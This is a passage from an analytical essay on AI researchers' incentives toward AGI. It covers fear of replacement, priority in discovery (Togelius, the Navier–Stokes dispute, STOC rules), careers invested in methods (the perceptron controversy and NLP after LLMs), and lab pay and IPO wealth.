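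According to gentic.news, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in a follow-up survey in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that the model Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions this estimate, because a fourfold gain should have sped up AI progress dramatically. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing, and partly because such questions are hard to answer accurately. Researchers who overestimate how much AI helps them may also overestimate how soon it could replace them.

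### Do threatened experts reject AI?

The closest comparison is from medicine. In *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Ekaterina Jussupow, Kai Spohrer and Armin Heinzl described a general medical AI system to 164 medical students and 42 experienced physicians. They asked how much it threatened physicians' standing as experts and their ability to work independently. Participants who felt either threat more strongly were more resistant to the system. Students felt more threatened than physicians and were more resistant.

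Among people who thought such systems were relevant only in the distant future, resistance was less strongly linked to the threat to doing the job and more strongly linked to the threat to expert standing. If that carries over to AI research, a researcher who thinks AGI is far off might still dislike the idea for the reason Turing gave, that it is an insult to clever people. But the study is correlational, and people who dislike a system for other reasons, such as doubts about its accuracy, may be quicker to call it threatening.

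Experts can also undervalue machines without feeling threatened. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that professionals who forecast for a living relied less on an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. Overconfidence alone would explain why they discounted the advice.

Much of this may not apply to people who build AI. When a physician uses a diagnostic system, its success is someone else's achievement, but for an AI researcher, building a system that does her job may be the best work of her career. Researchers at the labs have also adopted AI tools enthusiastically. By October, OpenAI's researchers averaged 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of their own work, an elevenfold increase. Use is uneven, though. In August, the median user in OpenAI's research organization spent a little over $600 a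 day on agents at list prices, while the top tenth spent more than $7,000. Some light users may be reluctant, but others may do work that agents are bad at, and OpenAI counts managers and support staff as researchers, so reluctance can't be inferred from low spending alone.

Researchers who use AI tools also don't necessarily welcome more capable ones. A researcher can use agents all day because her colleagues do and still hope the agents stop improving.

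### Why people build their own replacements

The people closest to being automated are building the automation, and many of them have enough money not to need the job. This is a serious problem for the idea that AI researchers resist AGI out of fear for their jobs. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed researchers at frontier labs off the record, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a conversation recorded in June 2026 that almost all of them had no idea when she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Most people she knew in the industry expected mass job losses within a few years but kept building AI.

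A researcher who is afraid of AGI might still work on it, partly because one person's refusal would barely delay it. This does not show that researchers are afraid, and Sun's account offers other motives for the work, including optimism about what AI will do for humanity and a belief that its development is inevitable.

Sun also reports that some researchers want to secure their own future before AI creates a "permanent underclass" of people whose labor is worth little. To someone who expects this, a few years of lab pay and shares are the best protection available, and a worse outlook for jobs is a stronger reason to join a lab now. Fear of losing one's livelihood can therefore speed up work on AGI, which does not fit the theory well. Sun is a journalist who interviewed friends, acquaintances and strangers, so the interviews show that the motive exists but not how common it is.

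Wealth makes losing a salary less threatening, but it does little for an engineer who misses programming. Wealthy researchers who hate what the work has become can afford to quit. Their employer's surveys then cover only the staff who stayed, who will seem more content with automation than the profession as a whole.

The objection is much weaker outside the labs. A doctoral student in machine learning has spent years acquiring skills that agents are learning quickly, and she usually has no shares in an AI company to offset the loss if those skills become less valuable. She also has less of the experience that helps senior staff supervise agents well. One senior engineer at Anthropic, who had learned the trade "the hard way", thought that someone starting out now would need deliberate effort to develop the same ability. If fear of replacement turns AI researchers against AGI, students and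 junior academics should oppose it well before the people Anthropic and OpenAI interviewed do.

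## The wish to make the discovery oneself

If AI did all the research in machine learning, a tenured professor in the field could keep her salary until retirement, but she would lose the chance to find anything out first. Scientists care a great deal about being first, and the sociologist Robert Merton tried to explain why in a 1957 paper, *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*.

Merton started from how often scientists, including Galileo and Newton, have quarreled over priority, meaning recognition for having made a discovery first. He noticed that friends and compatriots with no claim of their own often joined in, sometimes more angrily than the discoverers, and concluded that the quarrels come from the way science rewards people rather than from vanity. An inventor can patent a machine and charge for its use, but a scientist who publishes a theorem keeps only the credit. Jobs and prizes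 follow from that credit, so a researcher who comes second by a week may get almost nothing for years of work.

In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton wrote that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", meaning that if one person had not made them, someone else would have. Scientists therefore already risk being beaten to a result by a rival, but AGI could beat them to every later result.

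### Inventing AGI and making other discoveries

An AI researcher may want to help invent AGI. She may also want to keep making ordinary discoveries, such as a better training method, that AGI would make before her if it existed. People who talk about scientists' love of discovery tend to treat these two wishes as one, but the wishes give her different reasons for wanting AGI sooner or later.

| What happens | If she wants to invent AGI | If she wants to keep making discoveries |
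|---|---|---|
| Her own lab reaches AGI sooner | She gains | She loses |
| A rival lab reaches AGI sooner | She loses | She loses |
| All labs slow down equally | She gains little, and loses if she retires before AGI arrives | She gains |

Researchers who want to make the discovery themselves have a reason to hurry or to slow down their rivals, but not to slow down anyone else. Merton (1968), in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, discussed the example of James Watson's memoir of finding the structure of DNA, with its race for priority and its "champion rival who must be defeated". Watson had good reason to hope that his competitors at Caltech would get stuck, but no reason to hope that the structure would stay hidden for another twenty years.

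This wish is probably strong in only a few people, since AGI is likely to come from a company with thousands of employees. OpenAI credited its Navier–Stokes proof to "an internal OpenAI system". A researcher who joined a lab to become famous for discovering AGI may end up as one of a very large number of people credited, or may not be credited at all.

The best-known remark about the appeal of discovery comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who was then working at Google. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes Hinton talking to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at a conference at the Royal Society in London. Hinton said he thought political systems would use AI to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery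 is too sweet."

Just before making this remark, Hinton had told Bostrom that he expected AI of the kind they were discussing "no sooner than 2070", when he would be 122, so the discoveries that tempted him must have been nearer ones than AGI. Those discoveries also brought AGI closer. A researcher who wants to keep making discoveries therefore has a reason to want AGI to come late, but also a reason to do work that makes it come earlier. Hinton's remark also shows that a researcher can expect harm from a technology and still work on it simply because the work is interesting.

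Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, told the same conference that his company planned to "solve intelligence" and then use it "to solve everything else". He spoke of building artificial scientists to work on disease, poverty and climate change. Someone with that plan wants machines to make the remaining discoveries. A researcher who had hoped to make some of them personally might find the plan less welcome.

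### Togelius's plea

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University who studies AI and games, heard a similar plan at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, where a panel on AI for science was discussing how to replace people at every stage of research. He stood up and told the panelists that what they were doing was evil. He explained why the next day in a blog post, *Please, don't automate science!* (Togelius 2025), which gives the clearest first-person statement of the wish to keep making discoveries.

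He told the panel to look at the researchers in the room, most of them young, who had come because they loved research and wanted to add to human knowledge. Removing people from science would deprive them of "the activity they love and a key source of meaning in their ...". He objects to strong science automation, which makes people redundant, but not to what he calls weak science automation, in which they keep important roles.

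People who oppose AGI to protect their own work risk looking selfish. Togelius made the same charge against people who automate science, calling it "incredibly egoistic" because they enjoy inventing the methods and leave the next generation nothing to contribute. He asked why they wanted to "rob" their children, by which he meant students too, of the most meaningful activity in the world. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, raised a similar prospect in 1965, when he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

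Togelius's concern for later generations makes his position hard to explain by self-interest alone. He wants people never to become redundant in science, whereas a researcher who cared only about her own discoveries would be content if AGI arrived after she retired. However, a selfish researcher might also prefer to cite the interests of later generations.

Togelius also admits that he "actively works on the kind of AI methods used for automating science". He reconciles this by distinguishing AI tools that make people more productive, which he likes, from tools that replace them. But the same method can do either. With a few additions, a program that suggests experiments to a scientist can run them without her, and Togelius concedes that he doesn't know exactly how to get the tools without the replacement. In the terms used earlier for resistance, he hasn't withdrawn from the work, but he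 does speak against going faster. His reason isn't fear of AI catastrophe, and another post on his blog is titled "AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms".

He reports that most of the people who talked to him after the panel thanked him for putting their own worries into words, while others asked whether he was joking. The thanks show that other researchers share the wish, but people who agree with a speaker are more likely to come up and say so.

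### Whether cures matter more than who finds them

One panelist asked Togelius whether he would put the joy of doing science above a cure for cancer and the possibility of immortality. He answered that people will cure cancer eventually anyway, and that curing it sooner is not worth it "if that means we can never do science again".

Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year. If automated science would bring a full cure five years sooner, keeping people in charge of the research would mean almost 50 million more deaths. Most of those deaths would be among people other than the scientists, who would get most of the meaning from the work. A researcher may accept a later cure for herself, but a general delay would impose that wait on patients who have never had the chance to do research and may not care who finds the cure.

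The arithmetic assumes that only science without people could find a cure that fast. Togelius is asking for a fairly small sacrifice if researchers with good AI tools would take three months longer than AI alone, but his position is very hard to defend if they would take thirty years longer. Nobody knows how long the delay would be, and he doesn't estimate it. His statement that human agency must be safeguarded "at almost any cost" suggests he would accept a long one.

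*The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (2026) gives his side some support by arguing that academia exists to advance knowledge "for humans" and to educate the young. This argument is stronger for cosmology than for medicine, because a drug cures a patient whether or not anyone understands how a machine found it, while a theory of the early universe is of little use if nobody understands it. People would therefore have to stay involved in cosmology, at least to learn what the machine had found.

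Another panelist compared science to chess, which many people enjoy although computers play it far better. Togelius replied that he loves games but finds them less meaningful than advancing human knowledge. Merton's account of priority suggests another difference. Chess players compete with one another, so they can still hold a human world championship even though programs play better. In science, priority goes to whoever makes the discovery first, so a scientist who proves a theorem a week after a machine does not get it.

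Other people at the event told Togelius that science would always need people, or that full automation was too far off to argue about. He said he hoped they were right. Others compared automation to a train that nobody can stop. He called this "remarkably cowardly" and said automation was a truck with a steering wheel. One person remarked that anyone who automates science without worrying about the end goal must be a psychopath. Togelius suggested, more kindly, that such people might not really believe in what they are doing. He may well be right about many of them, since most researchers expected it to be a long time before AI took over their own job.

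### A paper in his own style

In May 2026 Togelius tested how close the replacement was, and described the result to two mailing lists for researchers on AI and games. He told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write a paper in the style of himself and his frequent co-author Georgios Yannakakis (Togelius 2026, *Where we're at*). The agent had to find the idea, write the code and run the experiments without asking him anything, and it finished in about an hour.

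Togelius found the paper boring and thin, but he could see no major errors and thought it had a decent chance of acceptance at any of three conferences in his field. He pointed out that anyone with a $20-a-month subscription could produce a hundred such papers for the next deadline. He proposed that conferences end anonymous submission, so that people have to answer for what they send in. He also said "I want to be wrong" and asked his colleagues to correct him.

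Some of them did as asked. Matthew Guzdial thought that the results were not statistically significant and that the account of earlier work was poor. Peter Mawhorter sent a list of 18 faults, then revealed that he had made up more than half of them. The real ones included a citation of an article that doesn't exist. He argued that all 18 were plausible, and that ruling them out takes about as much work as doing the research oneself. An author who skips this checking leaves it to the reviewers. Zuozhi Yang, by contrast, told Togelius that the paper was impressive for a prompt with so little human input.

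These judgments are a small test of whether researchers' wishes affect what they believe. Togelius wanted the paper to be bad and still judged it acceptable, which is some evidence of his honesty, although a capable machine also makes his warning more urgent. Mawhorter refuses to use language models on ethical grounds and rated the paper much lower. But he supported his view with a missing article that anyone can look for, and that Togelius had overlooked, so his motive is no reason to ignore him. His broader claim that AI saves little effort once someone has checked the output is weaker now, because computers can check many AI-written mathematical proofs.

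Mawhorter also disagreed with Togelius about what people would lose. Even if machines did science far better, he wrote, people could hold their own conferences and share what they understood, "even if they are sometimes reinventing things the robots already discovered". These conferences would be something like human chess championships, which continue even though computers play better. Whether they would satisfy researchers depends on whether those researchers want to understand things, which they could still do, or to add to what the world knows.

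### The quarrel over Navier–Stokes

Mathematicians' reactions are useful for comparison because AI reached their most famous problems first, but those reactions don't show what AI researchers want.

Tristan Buckmaster's unpublished work was a collaboration with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. In August 2026, with a lot of help from AI, they showed that the Euler equations, a simpler relative of Navier–Stokes, can break down under a smooth outside force. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumors on September 1 that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and it started its own effort in response. It later realized that the rumors were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result twelve hours after the pair announced theirs.

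Both sides agree that OpenAI first heard a rumor, but they disagree about whether it got anything more. Live Science reports that Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof also used an outside force, an approach that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed and almost nobody else was pursuing. He and Alpöge had also put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. He says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on them. He also says he hasn't seen the proof and isn't accusing anyone. According to Scientific American, he also alleges that OpenAI offered him sole authorship of a paper presenting its model's result and wanted to leave out Alpöge, who works for a competitor.

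Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI denies having seen the pair's work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models. It says it gave separate groups of agents every official version of the problem, which would explain why some of them used an outside force. Its agents' result on the Euler equations differs from the pair's because it needs no such force. OpenAI recognizes the pair's priority on the forced version and does not intend to claim the Millennium Prize.

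Buckmaster defends the credit due to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa as well as his own, much as bystanders did in the priority disputes Merton described. Neither he nor Alpöge opposes AI, since they used it throughout and Alpöge works for a company that builds it. Their quarrel with OpenAI is about who did what, and they could have had the same quarrel with a human team. It is evidence of how much priority matters to researchers, but very little evidence that they want AI to stop.

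The mathematician Terence Tao was more worried. He wrote that even a rumor that someone is working on a big problem can now set off an enormous AI effort that solves the problem before the original project is finished. He feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas to keep from being overtaken. Turing's masters would hide their methods for a different reason, to avoid being replaced, but AI companies would have less to learn from in either case.

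Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed an open letter three days after OpenAI's announcement. Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that they criticized AI labs for putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and the passing on of mathematical understanding. Of these concerns, only attribution is about credit for being first. The signatories already have about as much recognition as mathematics can give, so fear of missing out on recognition probably had little to do with the letter.

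### What the STOC rules protect

The most concrete response has come from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, the committee limits each author to five submissions, publishes all submissions with their authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work.

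These rules allow both authors and reviewers to use AI, which doesn't fit the idea of a profession defending its territory. The year before, STOC's *Experimental Program* had even offered authors feedback on their drafts from a tool based on Google's Gemini model. A committee that wanted to reserve discoveries for people would have banned results that AI found, or listed them separately.

The limit on submissions protects reviewers from a growing workload. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. The video requirement protects human understanding and guarantees people a role, since a correct proof that no author can explain doesn't qualify. But neither rule slows down anyone's AI, because a company that solves a problem with ten thousand agents can publish the proof on its own website, as OpenAI did.

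Publishing names also has a drawback. When Togelius proposed this for his own field, Christian Guckelsberger replied that it invites bias against newcomers, who have no reputation to rely on. Guckelsberger also noted that people who had AI write a paper could still learn to explain it as if it were their own, and that some would do so because they want to be the author, even with no career advantage. STOC's video would not reveal this. The new rules still let people get credit for a discovery, but don't help those who want to have made it themselves.

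## Careers invested in particular methods

A researcher can lose from a discovery even if she never hoped to make it herself. If she has spent fifteen years on one approach to AI and a different approach succeeds, much of what she knows becomes less useful and her papers matter less. This gives her a reason to doubt the rival approach and to hope that others doubt it too.

In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber published "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery" in *Science*. In the subtitle he complained that scholars had not yet examined such resistance as closely as resistance from religion and ideology. The paper had been cited 173 times by 2004, according to *resistance to scientific discovery*, an email from the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (2004) to another scholar.

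### Sunk costs and assets

The fifteen years are a sunk cost, because the researcher cannot get them back whatever she does next. They should not affect her choice of method, although people often let sunk costs influence their decisions. Her skills and reputation differ because they still have value that she could lose.

Suppose a researcher can write four good papers a year with her own method, but only one with a rival method, where she is a beginner. Even if she privately thinks the rival is better, her career benefits more from staying with her own method until the field values a paper on the rival more than four times as highly as a paper on hers. Her choice of research topic is therefore weak evidence of what she believes.

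The value of her papers also depends on what reviewers, funders and students think of the method. She gains by persuading them that the rival method will fail, and she will probably be more persuasive if she believes it herself, so motivated reasoning is a real possibility.

A career invested in one method can give a researcher a reason to doubt a competing route to AGI, but it gives her no reason to oppose AGI itself. She might be delighted if her own method achieved it. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents said that scaling up current methods was unlikely to yield AGI, which is likewise a judgment about one route.

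### What happened when star scientists died

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because they change their minds. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this claim in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. Using an algorithm that compares articles' words and keywords, they found 3,076 small subfields around these researchers' recent papers and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields in which the eminent researcher was still alive. Publication trends in the two groups were similar before the deaths, so the deaths probably caused the later differences.

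After a star died, the star's former coauthors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. Everyone else published 8.6% more, which made up for the coauthors' decline within five years. The increase was largest, at about 38%, for papers that went on to rank among the most-cited 1%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not clearly change. Most of the extra papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before.

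Eminent scientists seem to keep other people's ideas out of their fields, but the results don't show that they mean to. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars had sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and only three had edited journals, so few were in a position to block anyone. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure, which could happen even if the star didn't doubt the outsiders' ideas or know about them. The stars' coauthors may have done more to keep outsiders away. Where coauthors of the most eminent stars had served on funding panels, outsiders' papers did not clearly increase after the star died. However, this comparison rests on few subfields, and the coauthors may have funded the work they thought best.

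The outsiders moved into the star's subfield from other topics and did not publish more in total, so the deaths changed the direction of research more than its speed.

The findings may not apply to an upheaval as large as the one in AI. Azoulay and colleagues studied fields in which most work was routine. They note that earlier research found little support for the idea that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than novices do. Established scientists may lose too much by ignoring such a theory once it has appeared. Azoulay and colleagues also warn that fields may develop differently if research requires expensive equipment, as much AI research now does.

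### The perceptron controversy

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network, which learns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. At a press event in Washington, a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of its visual field, and was correct 97 times out of 100. *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which funded the research, expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

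Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was the best-known critic. He favored symbolic AI, in which a program reasons by applying explicit rules to symbols. In 1969 he and his colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could and could not do. Research on neural networks began a long decline around this time, and many people came to believe the book had caused it.

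The rivals had reputations and funding at stake. The Navy funded Rosenblatt, and Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, notes that the Office of Naval Research also helped fund Minsky's early work. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for his doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). Minsky told him that neural-network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" although the machines did not seem to be getting anywhere. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert admitted to "some hostility in the energy behind the research" and to thinking that neural networks were a waste of money and effort, but he said that most of the motivation for the book was intellectual.

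Charles Rosen, who had worked on a competing neural-network project at the Stanford Research Institute, suspected envy. He told Olazaran that Minsky was upset to see an "upstart" become famous in a field that Minsky had abandoned for lack of success. Rosen was on the other side of the dispute, so he was not a neutral witness. Still, time invested in a method does not always make people loyal to it. Minsky and Papert had both spent years on neural networks, yet they did not defend the perceptron. By the 1960s Minsky had moved to symbolic AI and had little to lose if neural networks failed.

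Minsky also did not oppose AGI. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. He denied having said it, but he and Rosenblatt disagreed about how to build intelligent machines, not whether to build them.

His technical criticism was correct for the simplest networks. A perceptron with one layer of adjustable connections multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. Suppose that there are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the machine should answer "yes" only when they differ. Its weights *a* and *b* must then meet four conditions:

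- Inputs 0 and 0 require "no", so 0 ≤ *t*.
- Inputs 1 and 0 require "yes", so *a* > *t*.
- Inputs 0 and 1 require "yes", so *b* > *t*.
- Inputs 1 and 1 require "no", so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

If *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*, their sum is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so the sum is also greater than *t*, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find any.

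A second layer solves the problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is 1, another can detect that both are, and a third can turn on if the first is on and the second is off. Rosenblatt knew he needed more layers, but he had no efficient way to train them. In 1962 he published a list of fifteen unsolved problems that included this one.

Minsky and Papert went beyond their proofs when they wrote that extensions of the perceptron would probably be "sterile" too. In the 1980s researchers found effective ways to train networks with several layers, and almost all leading AI systems are now neural networks. Papert conceded in 1988 that their book had been misleading in suggesting that one-layer networks were central to the approach. He was still not very impressed by the new networks. His doubts were fairly reasonable, since one network had needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn to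 tell whether two inputs differed.

Mikel Olazaran's *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) examines the popular belief that Minsky and Papert had proved that progress with neural networks was impossible. Olazaran argues that this "official history" arose because symbolic AI was becoming an established field and its researchers needed to justify their claim to resources and authority. On this account, the researchers' interests influenced how people remembered the proofs more than the content of the proofs did.

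In his thesis, Olazaran goes further and treats the winning side's technical superiority as a result of its victory, not a cause. That may help a historian avoid hindsight, but the four conditions would still be contradictory if Rosenblatt had won all the funding.

Neural network research was already in trouble before the book came out. Olazaran found that by the mid-1960s two of the three main groups were struggling to get their machines to work. Bernard Widrow's group applied its techniques to adaptive filters and antennas, where its skills were still valuable. Rosen's group had fewer such options and switched to building a robot based on symbolic AI. Minsky's arguments had been circulating at conferences for years and probably contributed to the crisis, but the researchers' own results were also disappointing.

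Money and hardware mattered as well. Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* blames government funding cuts and excessive hype, as well as Minsky. A commenter on the essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that the chips needed for large neural networks would have been unaffordable at the time. If so, Minsky's opposition may have delayed the field less than his critics think. But finding a better training method would have depended more on ideas than on hardware, and people are less likely to look for one in a field considered dead.

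### Language researchers and large language models

Researchers in natural language processing, who try to make computers handle human language, went through a faster upheaval. Many had built systems for single tasks, such as translation or judging whether a sentence is positive, and some drew on years of training in linguistics. Large language models could do most of these tasks without anyone building in knowledge of grammar. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers for an oral history of the change.

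Many researchers dismissed the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, when Google introduced it in 2017. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University recalled a workshop where one of its inventors stressed how little the design owed to any insight about language, and most of the audience concluded that it was "all just hacks". R. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, remembered his research team deciding that transformers were "clearly just a flash in the pan".

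In a reading group at the University of Texas, the professor, Ray Mooney, was unimpressed by the transformer, but his student Nazneen Rajani and others thought they might be seeing a turning point. This fits the idea that people with more invested in older methods are slower to accept a new one. However, it is only one reading group, recalled eight years later by a student who turned out to be right. Mooney still thinks the transformer is the wrong model of language, though he says he had not realized that a wrong model could do "amazing things" with enough data.

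Other researchers changed their minds within days. When Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, got access to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, he planned to show his group that it was a "party trick" by giving it logic questions he expected it to fail. After several attempts, he told them he had been wrong. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried the model on his former students' dissertation topics. He found that he could probably reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, and had what he calls a "career-existential crisis". He did not try to protect his life's work by dwelling on the model's mistakes.

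The release of ChatGPT in 2022 devalued whole lines of research. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that many of the problems people were working on disappeared in a day. A week later, someone at a leading conference asked whether that conference would be the last. Hugging Face, the AI company where Rajani worked, dismissed part of its research team and told her to choose between two kinds of work on language models if she wanted to stay. Some doctoral students formed support groups. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student, knew nobody who quit, but saw people slow their work or become cynical. Discouragement explains this withdrawal better than a wish to delay AGI does.

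Callison-Burch said that it helps to have tenure "when something like this happens". Tenure protects a professor's salary even if their method fails, which makes the failure easier to admit. But professors usually have more reputation to defend than students do, so it isn't obvious which group should find the admission harder.

Julian Togelius and Georgios Yannakakis, both tenured, almost completely accepted the new situation in *Choose Your Weapon* (2023), which discusses what academics can still do when they cannot match companies' computing power. Writing two years before Togelius's plea against automating science, they said that "scaling works" and compared a professor whose topic attracts a big AI company to the owner of a small-town store when Walmart opens next door. One experiment, in which a company's AI learned to play Minecraft, had needed 720 specialized processors for nine days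 and cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

Their options included working on small models, finding flaws in large ones, joining a company, and giving up on important research. They mostly worked on AI for games, a subject that large companies were neglecting, so their expertise kept its value. They admitted that many academics resent the big labs, but said they had no wish to stop AI and hoped to help more people take part in it. The paper is therefore some evidence against the idea that losing out to a rival method makes people oppose AI.

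A few of the people Quanta interviewed remained unconvinced. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called the shift toward chatbots "a dead end". In 2020 she and Alexander Koller had argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They compared it to an octopus that could imitate the messages it intercepted between people without knowing anything about life on land. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen said she wasn't upset about language models because she didn't think they had solved language. Rogers may be calm because she is protecting her field or because she is right that important problems remain.

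People who have invested in language models have a matching incentive to overrate them. In late 2023 Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, showed that the latest GPT models became very bad at multiplication once the numbers had three or four digits. Some colleagues reacted "as if I'd hurt their baby", and people who had done no experiments themselves asked whether she had done hers correctly. Tal Linzen of New York University, who also works for Google, found it confusing to treat a debate as scientific when some participants had a stake in a company worth perhaps $50 billion. Such a stake probably gave them a stronger financial reason to believe that language models lead to AGI than the linguists had to doubt it.

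### Self-interest or knowledge

Researchers who have worked on a problem for decades have the most to lose from a new method, but they are also the most likely to notice its flaws. Minsky and Papert were right about one-layer networks, and Choi was right about multiplication. Older researchers had also seen methods such as the perceptron fail after great promises. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers, who described cyclical patterns in their field. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues point to an earlier shock from scale, which began in 2005 when much larger statistical models transformed machine translation. The field found plenty to do afterwards, so a veteran could reasonably have expected the same after the next shock.

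One way to tell self-interested doubt from informed doubt is to see whether doubters change their minds as results come in. Someone who doubts a method because of its known limits should become less doubtful when it overcomes them, while someone protecting a career is more likely to find a new objection each time. Potts did well on this test, because he chose questions he expected the model to fail and then reported that it had passed. Callison-Burch did well too, even though his own research was among the work that lost value.

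This evidence is encouraging, but Quanta's interviewees may be unusual. People who have admitted a mistake have a good story to tell a journalist, and those who left the field in disgust may be harder to find. Changing one's mind could also bring professional rewards. After ChatGPT's release, Callison-Burch was invited to testify before Congress, and Rajani's work on reproducing the system helped her raise money for a company. The admissions made in 2020 are more convincing because few language researchers could have expected such rewards then.

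The test also works only for claims that results can contradict. "This model will fail at logic questions" is such a claim, but "this model does not understand what it writes" may not be, because people disagree about what understanding requires. Bender never argued that the models would perform badly, so her refusal to change her position as they improve is not evidence of self-interest.

A better test would compare active researchers with equally expert, recently retired colleagues, who have less to lose. Nobody seems to have done this for AI, although some surveys allow rougher comparisons by seniority and citations. Researchers could also write down in advance which results would change their minds. This would be just as useful for people who have built their careers on language models, since they will have the most to lose if another method leads to AGI.

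## Pay, prestige and competition as reasons to go faster

A researcher who fears that AGI will end her career can still benefit greatly from building it. The companies competing to build it offer her money, shares, computing power and a part in a historic achievement, and she receives most of these rewards before AGI exists.

### What the labs offer

Anthropic's staff cost it an average of more than $100,000 per person per month, or more than $1.2 million a year, according to Hale (2026) in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. The average covers all staff, not only researchers, and presumably includes shares as well as salaries.

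Shares can be worth far more than a salary. When Anthropic listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026, it sold its shares at $83. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports that its staff held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, plus about 1.1 billion shares in other forms of pay. At the listing price, the average option would therefore yield a profit of about $80. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, values the staff's options and shares at $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees.

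Early employees hold much more than recent ones, so the average is misleading. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and 600 have more than $100 million. Fore, citing CNBC, gives at least 400 for the richer group. If 2,800 is right, the median employee probably doesn't have much more than $10 million.

Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. The rest stays tied to the share price for longer. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Cameron that the company's valuation "assumes it wins at absolutely everything". Employees who hold stock will be richer if Anthropic wins, even if they privately think progress is too fast.

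Anthropic's founders have about $19.9 billion each and have pledged to give away 80% of it, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge makes greed a less convincing explanation of what they do, but people who plan to give a fortune to good causes also have a reason to want it to grow. Kanchwala's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* cites a report that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that sudden wealth could distract staff from the company's safety mission.

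Competition between labs pushes pay up. The Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, argues that companies bid for a top researcher according to what they would lose if a rival hired that person. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Meta denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. Ben Mann of Anthropic said the offers were real, and cheap compared with the value such people create. Seerning thinks the extra pay depends on the race and will shrink when the race ends or when some other skill becomes the scarce one. If so, a coordinated slowdown would probably cut researchers' pay, and those who expect the bidding to end soon have a reason to earn as much as they can before it does.

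Seerning also cites a count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Turnover like this is not evidence of resistance, because a researcher who leaves one lab for another does not delay AGI by moving.

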